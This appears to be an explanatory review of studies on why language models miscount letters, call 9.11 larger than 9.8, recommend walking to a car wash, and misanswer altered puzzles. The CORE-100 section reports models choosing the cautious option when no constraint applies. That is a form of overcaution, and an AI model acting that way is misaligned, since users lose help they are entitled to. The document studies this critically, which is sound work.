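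The voice mode said it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that it was still using GPT-Live-1. That model can pass hard questions to a stronger one but had not done so here, so the failure is weak evidence about OpenAI's best models. It does show that spelling out a word is not enough if the model doesn't base its answer on the letters. By the time the model spelled out the word, its wrong answer was already part of the conversation, as it was when Bing's chatbot argued about the year.

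### What kind of error this is

Models miscount letters partly because they do not receive the letters that the user typed. Accuracy rises when researchers separate the letters or add spelling to the embeddings. But models may already have much of this information. Acharya and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which models could spell their tokens but often failed to use those spellings to manipulate text.

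If a model can spell a word and count separate letters, a wrong immediate answer is best explained as a failure to use an ability it has. This is probably true of GPT-4o-mini, which was right 97% of the time when it had separate letters and room to write out its work. Still, the model may be unable to combine the letters of several tokens without writing anything down, which an immediate answer may require.

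The small models that Datta and colleagues tested are more likely to lack the ability, at least when they have to answer immediately. They scored close to chance and gave much the same answers whatever the word was. The probes and interventions don't change this conclusion, because none of them made these models count letters correctly. The models might have done better if the researchers had let them write the letters out first.

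The models may also have answered a different question. Someone who asks how many r's are in "strawberry" may only want to know whether "berry" has one r or two, in which case "two" is a helpful reply. A model given the misspelling "strawberrry" may likewise answer for "strawberry". These readings could explain some of the famous examples. But Uzan and Pinter asked how many times a character appears in a string, which rules out both readings, and the models still got 23% of the answers wrong on average.

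## Saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.8

In July 2024, the singer Sun Nan finished ahead of Chanté Moore on a Chinese talent show, with 13.8% of the audience vote to Moore's 13.11%. Some viewers complained that 13.11 was larger, and 8% of the 5,191 people who answered an online poll agreed, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans*. Other viewers asked chatbots. The news outlet Yicai asked 12 chatbots whether 9.9 or 9.11 was higher, and eight chose 9.11.

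The number 9.9 is larger than 9.11 because it equals 9.90, and 90 hundredths is more than 11 hundredths. Researchers have mostly studied the pair 9.8 and 9.11, where 9.8 is larger for the same reason.

### Two accounts of the mistake

One explanation is that the model splits each number at the decimal point and compares the parts as whole numbers. The nines are equal and 11 is more than 8, so the model answers that 9.11 is larger. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes the error to tokenization, which often splits "9.11" into "9", "." and "11", and argues that the model compares the last tokens. Ni did not test this by changing the tokens.

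Some models do write out the faulty reasoning, however. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model described how to compare decimal numbers, found that the whole parts were equal, and then wrote, "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8." Writing out the steps helps models count letters, but it didn't help here because the steps included a wrong rule.

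The other explanation is that models are influenced by contexts in which 9.11 does come after 9.8. Version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.8, 11 September is later than 8 September, and verse 11 of a Bible chapter follows verse 8. The Bible-verse explanation dates from October 2024, when Kevin Meng and colleagues at the research lab Transluce demonstrated Monitor, a tool for examining a model's neurons (the individual units in its MLPs). They found that neurons associated with Bible verses and dates were active when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared the two numbers. When they switched such neurons off, the model changed its answer to 9.8. This suggests that the associations contribute to the error in that model, though they may not be its only cause.

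The two accounts are compatible, since a model could have learned the splitting rule from version numbers and verses. They differ on whether making the context clearly mathematical should help. TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reported that ChatGPT and Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, gave the right answer after users added "in terms of numerical value". But the users added this after a wrong answer, and a model that changes its answer whenever it is questioned would also switch to the right one, since there are only two options. Sixth Tone reported that most of the chatbots corrected themselves when reporters challenged them.

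Adding a zero does not distinguish the accounts either. ChatGPT seemed to do better with 13.80 than with 13.8, but both accounts would explain this, since 80 is more than 11 and verse 80 would come after verse 11.

### Numbers as strings of digits

Models may be prone to this error because of how they represent numbers. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama 3 8B to compare whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit. It was wrong for 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% that differed in the tens and 8% that differed in the hundreds. A model that worked with the sizes of the numbers should confuse 121 with 122 much more often than 121 with 821.

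Levy and Geva then trained probes on the model's internal states. A probe for the whole value found the exact number less than 1% of the time, but separate probes for each digit got every digit right 91% of the time. These probes placed the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Moving a state to the opposite side of the circle should therefore change that digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. When they did this, the model wrote the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases. A similar intervention on the number's overall size succeeded in less than 1% of cases. This suggests that the model makes some use of the separate digits, though it may also represent numbers in other ways.

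Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers, where a two-digit number is always larger than a one-digit number. To compare 9.8 with 9.11, a model has to line up the 8 with the first 1, because both count tenths. If it lines up the digits after the decimal point as it would for whole numbers, it gets the wrong answer. This would explain the mistake, but not why a model might make it in one prompt and avoid it in another.

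One possible reason is that context changes how a model treats digits. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate how similar pairs of whole numbers were. The ratings depended partly on numerical distance and partly on edit distance, which is how many characters must change to turn one number into the other. Edit distance alone explained about 31% of the variation when the prompt labelled the numbers as text. It still explained 16% when the prompt labelled them as integers, which suggests that the models treated even integers partly as text.

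### The same question in different layouts

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three layouts that differed only in the text around the question. In the main results, the model was wrong 100% of the time with the question between "Q:" and "A:", 95% of the time in its official chat format, and never in a simple layout that ended with "Answer:".

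An appendix contradicts these results. It gives the chat format a failure rate of 100% and lists the "Q:" and "A:" layout as the one that always worked. In both versions, the chat format almost always failed and a plainer layout always succeeded, but it is unclear which plainer layout that was.

Sandoval ran each prompt 1,000 times, but with random sampling switched off, as Venkatesh did, so the repeats add little evidence. A rate of 95% is also hard to explain, because identical runs should all give the same answer.

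To find the cause, Sandoval used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of the model into another. Copying a whole layer's state from the simple layout into the failing question-and-answer layout produced gibberish. Copying only layer 10's attention output, out of 32 layers, produced the right answer every time, but doing the same in layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying from the failing run into the working one brought the error back.

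Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval reports that copying any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads corrected the answer, but copying only seven did not, and neither did copying any combination of odd-numbered heads. Sandoval concludes that the even heads compare numbers and suggests that transformers may generally divide work between even and odd heads.

This conclusion is doubtful, because a head's number is only a label. Swapping heads 0 and 1 in a layer, along with their weights, would not change the model's output, so there is no obvious reason why training would sort heads into odd and even. The paper is also inconsistent about the repair. Its introduction states that no subset of the 32 heads achieves even partial success, but one caption gives each even head a success rate of 100% on its own.

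The copied states may have carried a preference for "9.8" rather than a better way of comparing decimals, because they came from a run on the same question that ended in the right answer. A researcher could check by copying states from a run on a different pair, such as 9.8 and 9.95. If the repaired model still chose 9.8 over 9.11, that would be better evidence that the states carried a method.

### How far one small model can support a general claim

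One model can disprove a general claim. If Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reliably compares decimals in any layout, its failure in the chat format does not show that it lacks the ability. But a claim about how transformers organise arithmetic needs similar results from many models, and Sandoval acknowledges examining only one in detail. The paper lists error rates for other models, including 25% for the post-trained Mistral-7B and 5% for a Gemma model, but these figures don't fit the ten runs per model it describes, which can only give multiples of 10%.

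Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers in the same model, which made the error on two of them. Copying the attention output fixed the error for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11. The model compared the other three pairs correctly in both layouts (8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25). If it always split numbers at the decimal point, it should have got all five wrong. Something more specific to 9.11 may be involved, such as 9.11 being a well-known date, but that would not explain the error on 10.11.

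### Signs of an error inside the model

Probes can sometimes detect an arithmetic error before the model has written it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on sums of two three-digit numbers. They examined the model's internal state at the equals sign, just before it answered. One set of probes predicted the first digit of the model's answer, and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer. Both were about 90% accurate or better in the last layers.

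The model got about half of these sums wrong, so a probe that is 90% accurate overall must identify the correct digit in at least about 80% of the model's errors. Comparing the two predictions, or training a single probe to recognise errors, showed with over 90% accuracy whether the model was about to answer wrongly. Accuracy was between 80% and 90% on word problems that the model solved step by step.

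The probes might have done the addition themselves, so Sun and colleagues checked an early layer. Other probes could recover the two numbers there almost perfectly, but the probes for the correct sum succeeded only in much later layers. If these probes were simply adding the numbers, they should have succeeded earlier. Sun and colleagues conclude cautiously that the state probably contains partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probe learns to refine.

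Detecting a wrong step rarely led the model to correct it. The researchers used a probe to flag suspicious steps and asked the model to redo them, but even the best prompts corrected only 21 of the 178 errors the probe had caught. This suggests that many of the errors were more than slips that a second attempt would fix.

Models show a similar gap between probes and answers when they compare numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked small models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Seven open models answered 50% to 70% of these questions correctly, but probes of their internal states identified the larger number more than 90% of the time. Two of the models almost always chose the second number.

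The probes had an advantage, because the researchers trained them on the task and gave the models only one worked example. When the researchers trained the models too, the models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, and to 95% when the training also made the comparison easier for a probe to read. Better internal representations therefore seem to help models answer, but these results do not show that the original models could have used the information they already had. Claims about suppressed letter counts have the same problem.

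### What it means to know which number is larger

Some researchers use "know" in a way that allows a model to know the right answer without ever giving it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes factual questions for which a model ranked a correct answer above every wrong candidate but never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. In this sense, a model could know that 9.8 is larger and still answer 9.11 in every conversation. Such knowledge may interest a researcher trying to improve the model, but it is little use to someone who relies on the model's answers.

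Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered that 9.8 is larger than 9.11 when the question was laid out in one way, but it was nearly always wrong in the format that its developers designed for conversation. If knowing means being able to give the right answer, then whether the model knows that 9.8 is larger depends on which layouts count. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

The correct answers may not show that the model can compare decimals. In all five of Sandoval's pairs, the larger number had fewer digits, so a model that always chose the shorter number would have scored 100%. A better test would include pairs such as 9.8 and 9.95, where the longer number is larger, and would present each pair in both orders. If the model passed in the simple layout but failed in the chat format, it could compare decimals and the chat format would be interfering. If it also failed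 in the simple layout, its correct answer about 9.11 probably came from a rule other than comparing decimals.

### How newer models do

The error persisted in some models released after 2024. *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports tests of GPT-5 models on the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11. The version without reasoning solved it in 4 of 50 attempts, whereas the main GPT-5 model solved it in 47 of 50, even with reasoning at its minimal setting. Putting the prompt on one line instead of three raised the non-reasoning version's success rate from about 10% to about 45%. Another user found that this version got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right.

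United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes a similar failure in Microsoft 365, where GPT-5 gave −0.21 as the solution to 10.9 = x + 10.11. The correct answer is 0.79, and x could be negative only if 10.11 were larger than 10.9.

16x Eval, a company that writes about testing models, reports that newer models generally treat the question as mathematical and answer it correctly. Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on a wide range of number tasks and found that Claude could reliably compare much longer decimals than the other two. All three still made errors on other tasks, especially with long numbers. More reasoning raised Gemini 3's accuracy on the longer problems from 63% to 85%, but used about 21 times as many tokens per request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, but as with "strawberry", we would learn little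 about them from a correct answer to the famous question.

### Which explanation the evidence favours

Missing information is the weakest explanation, because the prompt contains both numbers. At most, it leaves out whether they are decimals or version numbers. A model that reads them as version numbers is doing a different task from the one the user meant, and 9.11 is a reasonable answer to that task. This could explain some replies to the bare question, but not the wrong answers to equations or Qwen2.5-7B's reply, which explicitly treated the numbers as decimals.

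The best explanation for the GPT-5 chat model's errors is that it had the ability to solve the problem but usually didn't use it. It could subtract 5.11 from 5.90, and when a forum user told it to write numbers to the same number of decimal places, it added the zero itself and solved the equation. Without that instruction, it usually did neither. Its success rate also changed with line breaks, which suggests that it had a workable method but used it inconsistently.

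The smaller models may be unable to compare decimals. Qwen2.5-7B stated a false rule and followed it, which is what a model that had never learned to compare them would do, but one reply is not enough to establish that. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer when the layout changed, which suggests that it can compare decimals but does not always do so, provided it can also recognise that 9.95 is larger than 9.8.

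## Advising someone to walk to the car wash

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon posted a question that they had tried on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. After saying that the user wants to wash their car, it continues, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, an obvious fact that the question leaves out. All four systems recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

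Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, then put the question to 53 models. It gave them no other instructions and made them choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 chose "walk". When Opper asked each model ten more times, five were right every time (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models), 15 were right sometimes, and 33 were never right.

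Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs. The people answered quickly and had nothing at stake, so some of them probably didn't read the question carefully.

Wunderlich concludes that the right answer was not accessible to the 33 models that never gave it. Ten attempts per model are too few to show this. A model that answered correctly 25% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of failing all ten attempts (0.75 to the tenth power). One of the 33, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also answered correctly in most trials once Jo changed the instructions around the question.

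### Is the question ambiguous?

A common objection is that the user never says where the car is. Walking would make sense if the car were already at the car wash, or if the user wanted to look at the queue first.

The first of these readings fits the wording badly, because someone whose car is already at the car wash can't drive there in it. It also doesn't match the reasons most models gave. The typical wrong answer in Opper's test was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. In one answer, though, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which makes sense only if the car is already there.

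Jo tested the objection by specifying where the car was. Given only the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in none of 20 trials. It recommended driving in 6 of 20 when its instructions added that the user was at home with a Honda Civic parked in the driveway. Uncertainty about the car's location may explain some of the errors, but it can't explain the 14 that remained. About 10% of the wrong answers across the whole study stated that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

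Rewording the options can make the error disappear. Opper's later poll, *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, offered a choice between walking and taking the car, and all six models chose the car. One of them, GPT-5.4, did badly on similar questions in other tests. But "take my car" draws attention to the car as something to bring along, so the new wording removes some of the difficulty as well as any ambiguity.

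### Changing the distance

If a model takes into account that the car has to be there, the distance to the car wash should not affect whether it recommends driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this on seven open models. They asked about a car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and asked the same about a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near. For each prompt they computed a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

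*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. The score for the coffee shop should start above zero and fall as the distance grows, while the score for the car wash should be below zero at every distance.

In six of the seven models, the car wash score also started above zero and fell with distance. It was lower than the coffee shop score by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. These scores are logarithms of the odds in favour of walking, which were about 4,400 to 1 for the coffee shop and 134 to 1 for the car wash. The purpose of the trip made a large difference to the odds at that distance, but not enough to change the answer. The shortest tested distance at which this model preferred driving was 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres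 for the coffee shop.

Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint shifts the decision by a roughly constant amount but does not determine it. They extend this conclusion even to GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Its preference for walking was already weak, at 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so an average shift of 2.5 took it below zero.

This conclusion is convincing for the six failing models, because distance affected their answers when it should not have. The claim of a constant shift is weaker. Qwen3-8B's shift was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9. The researchers also point out that the two curves have similar shapes, with correlations of at least 0.80, but any two scores that fall steadily with distance will tend to correlate strongly. A model could reasonably be more confident about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres, so GPT-OSS-120B's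 falling score doesn't prove that it ignored the constraint.

The scores are also taken before the model writes anything, so they may not match its eventual answer. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving on this measure, but in Opper's test, where it wrote a reason, it chose "drive" in only one of ten runs.

### Five hundred everyday questions

To find out how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about everyday decisions and gave them to 14 models. In the 142 main questions, something obvious such as a short distance or a low price favours one option, but an unstated requirement rules it out. For instance, a sofa is too heavy to carry home on foot, and a petrol station doesn't repair tyres.

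The models answered 84.2% of these questions correctly on average. When the hidden requirement was that an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash, they averaged 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of requirement. On those questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1%, GPT-5.4 60.6% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. Most of these models can therefore notice unstated requirements in general, but they often miss this one.

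The researchers also varied the strength of the misleading detail in 19 scenarios, for example by placing the car wash right outside the front door or about two miles away. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest version to 84.3% with the weakest.

Another 141 prompts removed the requirement, so the obvious option was correct. For example, someone who only wants to pick up a gift card from the car wash can walk there. Models averaged 73.9% accuracy on these prompts, which suggests that they sometimes choose the cautious option even when they don't need to. But the rewritten prompts differed from the originals in many other ways, including an average length difference of ten words, so the comparison could not establish this.

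### Pairs that differ in one fact

The researchers therefore built a stricter test from 100 minimal pairs, called CORE-100. In one pair, the two versions differ only in whether the user has to move a couch or a lamp, which reverses the better choice. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the answer to each. Two more people checked that nothing else had changed. Ten models then answered each version seven times by choosing between two options.

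The main measure is selectivity, *S*. For a choice between walking and driving to a car wash, it is the rate of answering "drive" when the constraint applies minus the rate of answering "drive" when it does not:

*S* = *p*(drive | constraint applies) − *p*(drive | constraint removed)

In other scenarios, "drive" stands for whichever option the constraint would require. A model that always chooses that option scores 0 (1 − 1), as does a model that never chooses it (0 − 0). A model that switches correctly every time scores 1 (1 − 0).

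GPT-5.4 chose the option that the constraint requires 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% of the time when it did not, giving a selectivity of 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The human raters scored 0.867, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios, discarding those on which people disagreed.

The table shows six of the ten models. The last column gives the rate of correct answers for only the 16 scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination.

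| Model | Chose the option when required | Chose it when not required | Selectivity | Correct on car-wash-type scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
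| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | not reported |

All ten models applied a nonexistent constraint more often than they missed a real one. GPT-5.4 often made both mistakes, missing about half of the constraints of the car wash type and choosing the cautious option in nearly a third of cases where people saw no need for it.

### Right for the wrong reason

Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time a constraint applied, so a test of only questions like the original would give it a perfect score. But in 19 of the 100 scenarios, it made the same choice after the constraint was removed, so its first answer in those cases is no evidence that it had noticed the constraint. In the other 81 it switched, which is good evidence that the constraint affected its answer. It ranks first of the ten models on ordinary accuracy and fourth on selectivity.

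The pairs do not show why Claude Opus 4.6 failed to switch. It may tend to choose the more cautious option. Or it may have identified the real constraint in the first version and assumed a different one in the second, such as a lamp being too fragile to carry. Li and colleagues therefore use "right for the wrong reason" only to describe a pattern of answers, not what happens inside the model.

Perplexity's Sonar gave a clearer example, because Opper's test required it to give its reasons. In the first run it correctly chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. Wunderlich reports that in the next ten runs Sonar made the same argument each time but concluded that the user should walk. Any test that scored only the final choice would have counted the first answer as a success.

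### Prompts that seem to fix the error

Jo tried several sets of instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials each. The model still never recommended driving when told that it was an expert adviser. Its success rate rose to 85% when the instructions added STAR, a method from job interviews that has the model describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order.

The second step seems to matter most. In all 17 successful trials, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task as getting the person there. The STAR instructions contain no facts about cars, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed. Writing down the goal put that knowledge into the text that the model used to generate the rest of its answer.

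The improvement did not carry over to a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 trials with the short STAR prompt. With the same STAR instructions inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product, the model's success rate was 0% with one user profile and 30% with another.

Jo attributes the drop to instructions that encourage the model to give its answer first, such as one to lead with specifics. In one reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, stated that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending that the user drive. The voice assistant similarly gave a wrong letter count before spelling out the word. But the long prompt also differed from the short one in length, subject and persona, and Jo did not change these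 one at a time. Jo also did not ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without STAR, so we don't know how much STAR contributed to its perfect score.

In the version that scored 30%, six of 20 replies recommended driving, but only two of the six mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Five other replies mentioned this requirement without clearly recommending driving. Recognising the requirement was therefore largely separate from giving the right answer.

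Neither of Jo's studies included a version in which walking was correct, so a prompt that just made the model favour driving would have looked like a success. Li and colleagues checked for this with their minimal pairs. They tested three prompts on four models. Each prompt told the model to do one of three things: think step by step, list the conditions needed to achieve the goal, or break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires. Only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity by more than chance could explain. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.88.

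A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable, made performance worse. It barely changed DeepSeek R1's accuracy when a constraint applied, but it made the model choose the cautious option much more often when there was no constraint. The model's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

Asking the model to list conditions raised the share of the earlier 500 prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. The whole gain came from questions without a constraint. On the main questions, where the constraint applied, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question in that set, so its gain was not just extra caution. On the minimal pairs, however, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04.

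These results don't rule out that another prompt could help. Li and colleagues did not test STAR, and they required models to put their answer on the first line of the reply, the order that Jo found harmful. This may have kept the prompts from working in models that don't reason before they reply. Still, none of the four prompts raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on versions with a constraint by even one percentage point, and nearly all of its errors on those versions were in scenarios of the car wash type.

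### Impossible errands with many numbers

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues tested a related weakness that they call salience bias, in which prominent details distract a model from a basic requirement of the task. They wrote 1,145 requests for help with plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests contained about six numbers each on average, such as prices, times and distances, which gave the model something to calculate.

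A model succeeded if it pointed out the problem and did not go on to produce the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. Success rates were lower on requests that contained more numbers.

These figures greatly overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests until strong models failed them and kept only the versions that caused failures. Four of the 12 models tested, including the two best performers, had also been used in this process. Some failures were mild. In 44% of its replies, GLM-5.1 identified the problem early but still went ahead with the plan or calculation, and each of these replies counted as a failure.

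The researchers argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but the way a request is framed suppresses it. As evidence, they took replies in which four models had noticed the problem and helped anyway, and asked the same models about the underlying fact without the errand. All four handled more than 90% of the cases correctly. This is good evidence for those cases, but in each one the model had already shown that it saw the problem. The result shows little about the replies in which a model never mentioned the problem, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's replies and 60% of DeepSeek R1's.

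Wu and colleagues also report that short instructions to check whether a plan is feasible substantially raised the success rates of two models. But every request in their test was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Without similar but feasible requests for comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better judgement rather than more frequent objections. Li and colleagues found the same ambiguity in tests of the car wash question.

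### Evidence from inside the models

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) reports, based on probes and activation patching, that two open models represent the constraint internally. It describes the failure as a routing problem, in which the representation does not reach the part of the computation that decides between walking and driving.

The distance experiment suggests a slightly different account. The purpose of the trip affected the decision in all seven models that Li and colleagues examined, but the short distance affected it more in six of them. For Qwen3-32B, at least, the constraint is more accurately described as outweighed than as blocked. Each account could be true of some models, or the connection could be weak rather than absent.

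*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) found preliminary signs that an open model had settled on its answer to the car wash question before it wrote any of its reply. The study used an activation oracle, a method that describes a model's internal state in ordinary language. If the finding holds up, the model's reasons about fuel and exercise are justifications for a choice it had already made. The finding would also help explain why Jo's STAR prompt worked only when the model wrote down its goal before recommending anything.

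### How newer models do

Horrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II* (2026), collected 89 answers from consumer chatbots between March and May 2026, and 34 were wrong. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With reasoning on, all except GPT-5.4 were right. The identical wording suggests that the four options in the model menu shared a model or a stored reply, so these were probably not four independent failures. Each result comes from a single new conversation, and the prompt said that the car was dirty but not that the user wanted to wash it.

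Reasoning did not help every model. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus was wrong in all three of its modes. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer and then switched to a wrong one, but in May it answered correctly.

By July 2026, the best models made few errors of this kind. In CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in every car-wash-type scenario that had a constraint, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right in 96% of them. Other models still failed often. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

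None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Those models probably answer the original question correctly, but as with "strawberry", the answer is now too well known for a correct reply to show much. In Opper's later poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro referred to the published test in its reply. The question about tyres is a better test, especially when paired with a question about whether to walk across the street to pay a bill at the tyre shop. The results with impossible errands suggest that models can answer the short question correctly and still miss a similar problem in a longer request.

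### The likeliest cause

Missing information explains only a minority of the errors, although the question doesn't say where the car is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking in 70% of trials after Jo told it that the car was in the driveway. Stating the requirement itself works better. In CORE-100, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was about 81% when an irrelevant clause was added to the question and 97% when the added clause stated the requirement, for example that the couch is too heavy to carry. But most people would consider such a clause unnecessary, and it gives the model part of the reasoning.

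Few of the models seem to lack the ability altogether. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had answered the bare question by recommending walking, Jo asked how the car would then get washed, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The STAR result is better evidence because Jo's follow-up gives a strong hint, while the STAR prompt contains no hint about the car. Some smaller models may be unable to find an unstated requirement, even though they can use it once someone states it.

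The best explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's error is therefore that it had the necessary ability but didn't use it. This is probably also true of GPT-5.4, which recognised nearly every other kind of hidden requirement in CORE-100. The same explanation fits the opposite error. Claude Opus 4.6 switched its answer in 81 pairs, which shows that it can tell when a constraint applies, but in the other 19 its choice did not depend on whether the constraint applied.

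In a sense, the models were also doing a different task. Most of the wrong answers would be good advice on how to travel 50 metres, and in Jo's trials, how the model described the task matched whether it answered correctly. Horrocks reports that in April DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer, then took the question for a riddle and answered "walk". Models can make the same error on familiar puzzles when someone changes the facts. But a question that begins with wanting to wash a car cannot reasonably be read as a request for advice on travelling 50 metres. The task included working out what the user was trying to do, and these models could often do that when a prompt made them write down the user's goal first.

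## Giving the standard answer to an altered puzzle

The car wash question leaves out the fact that decides the answer, whereas an altered puzzle states it. Models often give the answer to the famous version anyway.

One famous puzzle has a row of 100 closed lockers and 100 people who walk past in turn. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second locker, the third changes every third locker (opening it if closed, closing it if open), and so on. The question is how many lockers are open at the end. Each locker changes once for every divisor of its number. Divisors usually come in pairs, such as 1 and 12, 2 and 6, and 3 and 4 for locker 12, so most lockers change an even number of times and end up closed. Only square numbers have an unpaired divisor, such as 6 for locker 36, so the ten lockers with square numbers end up open.

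If only the first two people walk past, the first opens all the lockers and the second closes half of them, leaving 50 open. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* that Gemini answered "10" to both this version of the puzzle and the original.

### Puzzles made easy

Malek and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 97 well-known puzzles and changed as few words as possible to make each answer obvious. They called the results "unpuzzles". They gave both versions to ten models and checked the answers by hand. Every model did worse on the unpuzzles, and the average score fell from 80% on the originals to 44%.

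To find out whether the familiar wording caused the errors, the researchers moved 64 of the unpuzzles to a new setting with the same logic. One unpuzzle has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can, because each purple chameleon can meet a different yellow one, and both then turn maroon. The new version replaces the chameleons with fans of three football clubs.

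| Model | Originals (97) | Unpuzzles (97) | Unpuzzles (64) | New setting (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88% | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88% | 60% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 87% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 48% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models in the second comparison did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 percentage points. This suggests that the wording of the famous puzzles caused some of the errors, but some of the difference would have appeared even if the wording had no effect, because of how the researchers chose the questions. They told the people writing unpuzzles to check that large models got the altered puzzle wrong, and to try another edit if not. For the new settings, they kept a rewritten question only if the model that wrote it could also answer it. Models probably do better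 than 44% on altered puzzles in general, because the unpuzzles were selected to be ones that large models got wrong.

The written solutions are better evidence, because they contain traces of the original puzzles. In one unpuzzle, four people and their supplies weigh 290 kg in total and have to cross a river in a boat that carries 300 kg. In the original puzzle, the boat carries only 100 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights, noted that the total was within the limit, and then wrote that they could not all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg". It planned five crossings. The original puzzle needs nine, so the model had reproduced the idea of ferrying people back and forth rather than a memorised number of crossings.

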